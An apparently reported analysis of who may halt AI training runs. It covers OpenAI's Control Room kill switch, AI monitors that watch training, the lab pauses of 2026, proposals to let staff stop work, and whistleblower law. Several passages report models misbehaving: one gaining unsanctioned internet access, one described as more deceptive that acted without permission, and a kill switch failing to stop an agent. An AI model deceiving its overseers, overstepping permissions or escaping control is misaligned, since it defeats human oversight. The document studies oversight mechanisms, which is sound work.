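According to The Indian Express, these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal use or public release. A senior reviewer's power under them to veto a training run therefore doesn't extend to releases.

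### A stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the job

A decision to halt work has no effect if the mechanism for carrying it out fails, as the breakers did at the Salem nuclear plant. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

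*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a person or an automated system orders a stop, the software refuses further requests from the job within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which arises because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the number of requests.

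The job's code may keep running after a stop, but it can't get anything more from the model. Researchers change that code often, so it would be a poor place for the only stop mechanism. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests, much as control rods fall into a reactor when it loses power. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this safeguard already applied to frontier research and would cover other research within days.

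CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. The monitor is another AI model that watches the one in training, so a halt may not require a human decision. It is less clear which runs each researcher can stop. A researcher who can cancel only her own experiment has ordinary control over her work. If she could cancel any colleague's run, she would have the technical means to exercise stop-work authority, but she would still need a rule that allows her to do so and protects her afterwards.

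CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts lead to a stop. So outsiders can't tell whether the system catches real problems or whether staff have started to ignore it.

### Rules in force and recommendations

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together many of these measures and also describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that models are now trained without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

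| OpenAI measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | In force |
| 30-minute rule for serious alerts | Announced in August as current practice |
| Control Room | In force for research, not for models that the public uses |
| Approved safety case for research jobs that use agents | Required by November |
| Automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | In force by November |
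| Dissent report, individual vetoes and automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Recommended in September, when OpenAI was beginning to apply them internally |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | Aspiration |

OpenAI turned at least part of its September advice into a rule with the November requirement for an approved safety case. That requirement doesn't establish that every approval now includes a dissent report and a separate veto for each reviewer. OpenAI also has its own systems for withdrawing a model after release, which it can do because it runs its most capable models as a service.

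### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted work several times in 2026, but its announcements generally attribute these decisions to the company as a whole. In July it paused employees' access to a model designed for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company then used those failures to develop new tests.

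After the first major incident that month, OpenAI paused research jobs in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely resume. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also pause internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not established that Astra was dangerous enough for the Critical level, but it paused the work because it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

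OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers trained smaller models and gathered evidence about their behavior.

In September a monitor detected that a model in training had gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

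In each case the company gave a reason for the halt, and in several it described the repairs. None of these accounts names the person who ordered the halt or approved the restart. SLAC's procedure, by comparison, names the officials who must agree before the most serious stops end. Because the companies' accounts omit this information, it is hard to know whether a safety official at OpenAI could have kept a run paused after the head of research wanted to resume it.

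Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The researchers had no reported power to block the release, but their findings persuaded the people who did. Test results worse than the previous model's may have been harder to dismiss than the two employees' earlier warning about monitoring. The decision also came after the summer's incidents, which may have helped.

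A company that halts a training run or a release can lose customers as well as time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it couldn't tell whether other companies applied comparable standards. An executive with veto power would face the same pressure.

### Whether objecting is safe

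The dissent report and the reporting policy both depend on employees believing they can disagree with management. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals and unclear rules were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

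OpenAI accused the three of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the norms of the time. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* quotes a research manager as saying that the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns.

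Neither side of the dispute mentions a halt, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI punishes people for halting work. But employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired may keep quiet, whatever the truth about these dismissals. It is therefore important to explicitly protect anyone who writes a dissent report. Accounts of the September guidelines describe the writer's task but mention no such protection.

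### Anthropic

Anthropic's main safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, notes that Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had adequate safeguards. Staff could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to that officer, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's conduct could go to the board. The policy called for internal procedures for pausing training, but it didn't let an ordinary employee order a pause.

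The Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer shared in the decision while the group only gave advice. But the officer also received complaints about breaches, so an engineer who believed the officer had wrongly approved a model would have had good reason to go to the board instead.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The change has a limited effect on employees, who could never enforce the pledge themselves. But it weakens their argument when they ask for a pause, because they can no longer point to a clear promise that the company has broken.

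In August, Anthropic defended its decision not to copy OpenAI's pause by saying that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that this decision was independent of any safety incidents, but doesn't identify who made it. Delaying a run that hasn't begun is easier than interrupting one, since no team has to abandon work in progress.

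### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a response plan goes to one or more company councils for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The councils include one for advanced AI safety and one for responsibility and safety. This arrangement doesn't identify anyone who can halt the work before a council meets.

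Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team decided on releases and could approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Meta also committed to pausing development if a model appeared uniquely able to help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. xAI's 2025 framework provided for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would materially increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. It proposed naming an owner for each major risk but did not specify who would order the shutdown.

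METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed three companies' policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies set conditions for halting development and release, and intended to explore oversight by boards or outside organizations for accountability. These policies were promises about what a company would do. An employee who thinks the conditions for a halt have been met still has to persuade someone with the power to order one.

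### An employee without an alert

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI looks at another team's training records and thinks the model is doing something dangerous that the monitoring system hasn't flagged. The engineer can report the concern, but someone else decides whether to stop the run. If the system had flagged the problem, response teams would have 30 minutes to rule it out, but the published rule sets no such deadline when a person raises the concern. The engineer could contact the head of safety, who may be able to veto the run at its next review. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* indicates that employees can also flag an incident for a response team to contain.

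With stop-work authority, the engineer could halt the run first and explain afterwards, and the company would have to protect her even if she was wrong. None of the five companies appears to grant that right, though any of them may have unpublished internal rules. In the table, "not public" marks details that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, and "not stated" marks points that the other companies' 2025 policies don't specify.

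| Question | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Meta, 2025 policy | xAI, 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Leadership; board committee for releases; response teams after an alert; automatic systems | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company councils, through the plans they approve | Leadership team for releases; not stated for development | Not stated |
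| On what grounds? | Inadequate safeguards, or a serious alert that teams can't rule out | Inadequate safeguards for the model's capabilities | Model reaches an alert threshold | Model could uniquely enable a catastrophe | Running the system would materially increase the likelihood of a catastrophe |
| What stops? | Training, testing, internal use or release | Training or release | Depends on the response plan | Development or release | The system concerned |
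| What happens next? | Investigation and repairs | Stronger safeguards | Councils review the response plan | More tests or safeguards | A more targeted response |
| Who may restart? | Not public | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated for training | Leadership team for releases; not stated for development | Not stated |
| What protects the person who stopped? | Policy covers people who raise concerns; protection for halting work not public | Promise covers people who report breaches; halting work not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Protection covers reports to government; halting work not stated |
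| May any employee halt other people's work? | No such right published | No | No | No | No |

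## Proposals to let AI staff halt work

An engineer at an AI company who distrusts another team's training run can report it but, as far as the published rules show, can't stop it. In an online discussion of why organizations struggle to develop AI carefully, one participant wondered whether the leading companies could give employees at every level stop-work authority. Someone replied that this was "definitely my dream" but still several steps away.

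The suggestion leaves most of the six questions open, including whether an engineer could halt any run or only her own team's, who would restart the work, and what would protect her afterwards. To adopt it, a company would have to give staff a technical way to stop a run, make a rule that let them use it, and convince them that they would keep their jobs. The technical part may now be the easiest, since OpenAI's Control Room can already cut off a research job within 35 seconds.

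The same discussion cited a German guideline on trustworthy AI. Under the guideline, developers should record which people or roles would shut an application down, and compare the drawbacks of a shutdown with the harm of carrying on. This is sensible preparation, but a company could comply by naming a single executive.

### A pause that any technical employee can start

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes a much more detailed proposal in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She supposes that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, and asks how to make such a project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should do this.

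Under her proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run on suspecting that it might create an extreme and imminent risk. Her examples include a model that tries to break out of its training environment or becomes persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it. Suspicion is enough, as at Hanford, but the suspected danger has to be much worse. The pause would work roughly like this:

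1. The employee contacts a designated person, who carries out the halt. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within the hour, the employee might send a written justification to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring.
3. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
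4. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who has to approve it.
5. If nobody resolves the concern lower down, the board decides whether training resumes. The technical team must first present a safety case.

The President could also order a halt through the same designated person. The data centre would have no outside connection, so nobody could send it a shutdown command from Washington.

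Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that an insider could sabotage the project by pretending to have safety concerns. She describes a weaker alternative, in which employees could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review the request quickly. But she worries that a model might become uncontrollable within hours or even minutes, before the review ended. She concludes that the most cautious policy is to let staff halt the run immediately, and that requiring senior approval after an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

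The time limit on each halt matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the project has 500 technical employees and one training run, and each employee calls one mistaken halt a year. If each halt lasts an hour, the project loses 500 hours, or about 6 percent of the year. If each lasts a day, the halts add up to 12,000 hours, more than the 8,760 in a year. A saboteur could call more than one halt a year, but someone who stopped the run every day would soon attract attention.

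The proposal is less clear about what happens if nobody senior responds within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse asks that a pause need approval to continue, which implies that the run would restart, but also that a run need a safety case to resume, which implies that it would stay paused. Under Swedish law, a safety representative's stop stays in force by default. The same rule would be safer here, provided that someone with the power to lift a pause was always on call.

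Relying on one person to carry out every halt is another weakness. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this person an intermediary, which suggests someone who can't refuse, but engineers also need to know what to do if they can't reach that person.

She gives more detail on protecting employees who disagree openly than on protecting those who stop a run. Employees could take a concern to a panel modelled on one at the NRC, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. They could appeal, and they could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them. She also wants whistleblowing law to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. But an engineer who halts a run can't easily stay anonymous, and the stop will probably turn out to be a mistake. The proposal includes no guarantee that a mistaken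 stop won't harm the engineer's career.

Hastings-Woodhouse supports her proposal with examples from other industries, but describes some of them inaccurately. She writes that pulling the andon cord automatically stops the line, but at Toyota it first calls for help, and the line stops only if nobody resolves the problem in time. A similar arrangement might suit less urgent concerns about a training run. She also writes that federal law doesn't enshrine stop-work authority, although federal rules have required offshore operators to provide it for more than a decade. The offshore rule would have strengthened her case, because it is a precedent for requiring private companies to grant such a power.

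At set points, such as before training begins or before staff start using a model, the project's board would have to approve the next step by a supermajority. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe each time, and internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk. Like hold points in nuclear work, these checkpoints would pause the project without junior staff or anyone else having to find the courage to object.

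A private company could copy most of this, though probably not the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project under an act of Congress, whereas a company's directors usually also have to consider investors. She argues that a single national project could enforce strict limits more easily than competing companies, which have a reason to loosen theirs when a rival pulls ahead.

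### Robinson's case for learning from nuclear plants

David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his essay for The Atlantic, in which he argued that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". OpenAI had relied on releasing models, finding their faults and fixing them. Robinson thought this had become too dangerous, because it guaranteed occasional failures and the models were now capable enough for one to be catastrophic.

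Robinson made two main demands, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to hire safety experts from industries that already manage dangerous systems, and to develop the science needed to make models behave safely when nobody is watching. Neither demand would give an employee the power to halt work, and he didn't ask for that power in a later radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). In that interview, he gave the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box but doesn't cause a disaster, because other safeguards catch the mistake. He wanted the government to make AI companies provide the same kind of safeguards.

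Stop-work authority relies on people to notice mistakes, but it can still be one of Robinson's layers of backup, which protect against human error. According to Globes, an Israeli newspaper, he pointed out that when a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't automatically shut the model down, as it should have. Another automatic switch might have helped, and so might an engineer on call who knew that she could stop the run without asking anyone.

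Globes also reports that Robinson couldn't recall a colleague at OpenAI with professional experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses. Such people would know how halt rights work and fail in practice. But hiring them wouldn't settle who may stop a run and on what grounds, or who may restart it. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson is still working out how to put his approach into practice.

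His reason for leaving also suggests that a halt right might not be enough. He considered staying to push for change, but he and his colleagues were so busy with one launch after another that they had almost no time to think about larger reforms. A safety researcher that busy might never look at another team's run closely enough to find a reason to stop it.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The company told NPR that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, OpenAI also said it didn't hesitate to pause training or delay launches when necessary. It had recently done both, which gives the claim some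 support. But the company made those decisions, and its reply doesn't address what an employee could do if the company decided not to pause.

### Organizing to put pressure on the company

The blogger Scott Alexander argued instead, on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, that employees who worry about safety and whose managers won't pause should organize and, if necessary, threaten to strike. They wouldn't need an officially recognized union, because two or more employees acting together over their working conditions already have some legal protection. A strike purely about public safety might not be covered.

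Alexander thinks the law matters less than how hard top AI researchers are to replace. If a dozen of them threatened to leave, he argues, the company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. Their pay supports this view, since competition for top researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). But a new graduate on the same team has much less leverage and might need famous colleagues to join in.

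He suggests several things that an employee organization could demand:

- fair treatment for people the company wants to discipline or dismiss
- a deadline for bringing in independent evaluators with the same access as employees
- information about how the company divides its computing power and how far AI is speeding up its own development
- an investigation when the company appears to have broken a safety promise

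Alexander argues that the last of these could help even a company whose staff trust it. At present, nobody inside the company can enforce an executive's promise, so outsiders have little reason to believe it. They might believe it more if an organized workforce were ready to protest a broken promise.

His most ambitious idea is an agreement between employees of rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a model whose design makes it harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one first. OpenAI's organized employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other was getting ahead. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build such a model, and that the agreement might be only borderline legal. Employees would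 also need a way to check that the other company wasn't building the model in secret, using staff who hadn't joined the agreement.

The group he recommends to employees who want to stay, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, has so far described more modest aims. It wants "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to a New York Times report published in The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the coalition in September 2026 after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The coalition's aims don't include an individual right to halt a training run, although it could eventually bargain for one.

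Past campaigns at Google give mixed evidence about how much employees can achieve. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* describes a large 2018 campaign against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 employees asked the company to refuse any classified work for the Pentagon, but Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that Google signed a deal allowing "any lawful use" of its AI. Google DeepMind's British employees voted to unionize in May. Both campaigns concerned military customers, so they are only indirect evidence about whether staff could stop a dangerous training run.

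A petition is even weaker. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement showed that concern reached the top of the industry, but it didn't stop any work, and it gave others far less power to pause a training run than Amodei already had at Anthropic.

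Alexander and Lovely both warn that researchers may soon lose their leverage, because they are building systems that could do their jobs. Alexander thinks this could begin as soon as 2027. A strike would achieve little once the company no longer needed the strikers. A right to halt work that was written into a contract or a law could outlast that leverage, provided the company still employed people who understood what they were stopping.

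### A threatened strike and a right to stop a job

Strikers withdraw their own labour, but the computers keep training the model until someone with access stops the run. The table compares Alexander's proposal with the pause that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

| Question | Right to pause a training run | Threatened strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Any one member of the technical staff | Enough hard-to-replace employees acting together |
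| On what grounds? | Suspicion of an extreme and imminent risk | Whatever the group agrees on |
| What stops? | The training run | The strikers' own work |
| What happens next? | Internal review within hours | Negotiation with management |
| Who may restart? | The board, if nobody resolves the concern earlier | Strikers decide when to return; the company decides what to do with the run |
| What protects them? | Dissent channel and whistleblowing law; no specific guarantee after a false stop | Scarcity, publicity and some labour law |

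Suppose an engineer notices at 2 a.m. that a model in training is attacking another company's servers. If she has the right to pause the run, she can do so and explain herself afterwards. To threaten a strike, she would first have to wake her colleagues, convince them and agree on a demand, and the attack might be over before management replied.

If executives decide to build a model that their monitors won't be able to follow, there is no run to halt yet. An engineer could stop each run after it began, but she would be using an emergency power to fight a policy, and managers would have a good reason to take that power away. Staff could instead challenge the decision itself by refusing as a group to build the model.

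Alexander doesn't specify how an organization would decide to strike. A simple majority vote might commit members who thought the project was safe, while requiring unanimity would let one person block the strike. Members would also need enough information to judge the danger, and the company may restrict what they can tell colleagues on other teams. These details could matter more than the choice between a union and an informal group, because executives are unlikely to take a strike threat seriously if they doubt members would carry it out.

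### Four designs compared

Companies could give the power to halt work to any employee, to designated safety staff or to a representative elected by employees. Employees could also act as a group without the company's authorization. The OpenAI guidelines would give the power to designated safety staff, by letting a head of safety veto a training run. None of the proposals above would give it to an elected representative, although this is the standard arrangement in Norway and Sweden.

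| Who holds the power | Strongest reason for | Strongest reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | The person who first sees a danger can act immediately | Mistaken or malicious halts could repeatedly interrupt costly work |
| Designated safety staff | They have the time and knowledge to judge technical evidence | They depend on management for their jobs and may share its assumptions |
| Elected representative | Employees choose the representative, so management can't pick someone compliant | Few AI companies have an organized workforce to elect or defend one |
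| Collective | It can challenge executives' decisions, even across companies | It is too slow for an emergency |

The case for letting any employee stop a run is that the company could respond to danger faster. As Hastings-Woodhouse argues, the technical staff working directly with a model will usually be the first to learn of a danger. Employees could use the power for sabotage, which is a real concern at companies whose work interests foreign governments and competitors, but limiting how long a halt lasts and recording who called it would remove much of that risk. Persuading employees to use the power would be harder, since workers in other industries often hesitate to stop work.

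Designated staff would hesitate less, because objecting would be part of their job. They would also be better at telling a dangerous result from a faulty test. But the quality staff at Davis-Besse had a similar role and still missed the problem. An AI company could reduce the risk of a similar failure by hiring some of its safety staff from elsewhere, as Robinson suggests, and by letting its board appoint and dismiss them.

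An elected representative would be more independent than any company appointee. Swedish representatives also seem to use their power sparingly, but they are backed by unions and a public authority. Andrias reports that only 1.3 percent of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. Tech workers may be growing more interested in unions. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, describes an employee at Meta's London office who began recruiting colleagues for a union after the company started tracking their computer use to train its models. Workers who organize over privacy or pay could eventually elect representatives who also handle safety.

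A company could combine these designs, because different people can start and end a halt. The most promising combination would let any technical employee stop a run for a few hours while safety staff investigated. An elected representative could then share the restart decision with management, much as the employee who stops a job does at Hanford. That would let staff stop a run quickly without letting people with a deadline to meet decide alone when to restart it. The representative would need access to other teams' training records, or she would have to take management's word that the run was safe.

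## Legal protection for AI staff who stop or refuse work

American law protects many AI employees who report a danger to the public, fewer who refuse to contribute to it, and apparently none who halt a colleague's training run. A hypothetical case illustrates these limits. Lena works on information security at a frontier developer in San Francisco, maintaining the isolated environments in which models train. She finds signs that a model in another team's run has been probing hospital networks outside the company. She reports this, but her manager tells her the run has to continue. She refuses to do further work for the run, and finally she halts it herself.

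### Reporting the danger

Lena's best protection at this stage is SB 53, a California frontier AI law signed in September 2025. Under FindLaw's text of the law, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that causes harm or a loss of control that injures someone.

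Nobody knows exactly how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that a court could read the definition as covering only part of a safety team. Lena has a good argument that she qualifies, because she helps keep the weights secure. A contractor doing the same job would probably have no protection, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee, but the final amendment removed that broader coverage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

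Lena must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and that this danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk, also on FindLaw, has three parts:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
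- The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

An autonomous attack on hospitals could meet all three. If a criminal were directing the model, the same attack might not count, however many people it killed. The death threshold is also hard to apply to an uncertain danger. Suppose Lena thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people. The test uses the number of people the attack would kill, which is far more than 50, rather than the expected number of deaths, which is 50. The risk must also be "material", and the law doesn't say whether a 1 percent chance is enough. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

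She may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside safety researchers, or colleagues without such authority.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company has to update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This is useful for a slow problem, but Lena's training run could be over before the first update. LawAI also points out that Lena needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If her fear is honest but unreasonable and the company works out who she is,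 this part of the law may not help her.

Employees outside the safety team have narrower protection. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblowing law, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 expanded what these employees can report by making it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risks or fail to follow its own published safety framework.

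If the company punishes Lena for her report, she must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Section 211 gives nuclear workers the same advantage. The financial remedies are less certain. LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts more litigation over what employees can recover. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation.

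The attorney general's power to act on a report like Lena's was also unclear, and LawAI saw no clear mandate to intervene unless a company had broken a law. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he relied on a law against unfair business practices and alleged a public nuisance. If a court accepts those claims, a report to his office could have more effect, though he sued four months after the attack.

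### New York, Washington and the European Union

New York's general whistleblowing law covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI reads as including significant harm to one person. If Lena worked there, she wouldn't have to fear 50 deaths to be protected. The law also protects contractors.

No federal law gives AI staff comparable protection. A bipartisan group of senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it was still in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in July 2026. According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities internally, to regulators, to the Justice Department or to Congress.

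It would give Lena a federal remedy for reporting, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it could leave out contract evaluators who test a company's models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because the most specific American rules on frontier AI are currently state laws.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the EU AI Act. To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and they can go to the press if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that California's SB 53 has no equivalent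 protection for relatives, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

The directive requires a suspected breach of the law, not just danger. This may make little difference for the most capable models, since the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knowingly let a model attack hospitals would probably be breaking that law.

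### Refusing to continue

Lena has much weaker legal protection when she stops maintaining the run's environment. SB 53 protects disclosing information and doesn't mention refusing work. The federal refusal rule that the Supreme Court upheld in the Whirlpool case doesn't help either, because it covers danger to the worker who refuses, and the model threatens hospital patients rather than Lena.

California's general whistleblowing law protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation. The employee generally has to show that the activity would actually have broken the law, whereas an employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe there was one.

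Lena's legal protection could therefore depend heavily on her company's safety framework. If the framework promises to pause a run when a model reaches the internet without permission, and the company carries on, she can argue that continuing would violate SB 53 and that she may refuse to help. Without that promise, she has little basis for the argument. When a company removes a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it may also remove a legal basis for its employees to refuse.

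New York's law gives employees better protection. It covers those who object to or refuse to take part in a practice that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the practice is legal. This is close to the protection that nuclear workers, sailors and truck drivers have, and it already applies to AI companies' New York offices.

The EU's whistleblower directive, like SB 53, protects workers who report concerns. A 1989 EU directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable, but a training run rarely exposes office staff to such danger. Beyond these directives, Lena would depend on the employment law of the country where she worked.

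### Halting the run

When Lena cuts off the run, she interferes with work that isn't hers, and none of the American laws above expressly protects that. She could argue that the company is really punishing her for the report she made an hour earlier. But the company can accept that her report was lawful and say it fired her for a separate reason, that she shut down a colleague's experiment without authority. She might lose even if the model really was attacking hospitals.

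The 1989 European directive comes closest to protecting Lena. It requires employers to ensure that workers who can't reach their immediate superior can take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences of a serious and imminent danger to themselves or "other persons". The worker mustn't suffer for it unless she was careless or negligent. Read literally, this could cover an engineer who can't reach her manager by phone at 2 a.m. and stops an attack herself. It wouldn't cover Lena, because she reached her manager, who said the run had to continue. A court might also decide that a directive on workplace safety doesn't extend to patients in a distant hospital.

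| Act | California | New York | US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Covered employees who reasonably fear a catastrophic danger; any employee who reports a suspected violation of law | Reasonable belief in a violation or a substantial and specific public danger | No AI-specific protection; bill in committee in July 2026 | Suspected breaches of the AI Act |
| Refusing | If the work would break the law | Same grounds as reporting | Danger to the worker, or joint action over working conditions | Imminent danger at work; otherwise national law |
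| Halting others' work | No express protection | No express protection | No express protection | Possibly, in an emergency when the worker can't reach a superior |

A company rule allowing any technical employee to halt a run would help Lena more than any of these laws, because the company could no longer easily claim she had acted without authority. She would still need the company to promise not to punish her for being wrong.

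### Refusing together

Lena might instead persuade her colleagues to refuse with her. The National Labor Relations Act protected the Baltimore machinists who left their freezing shop, even though they had no union. Scott Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten post that it could protect AI researchers too, and suggests that two employees need only put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union". He is right that the law doesn't require a recognized union, and it doesn't require the sign either. But labour law limits this protection in several ways that make his plan riskier than it sounds.

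The act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy. A well-paid researcher with no such role is still covered, but a team leader may not be. Alexander's plan relies on a dozen top researchers threatening to leave, and many of them may run teams, so the act may not protect the people with the most bargaining power.

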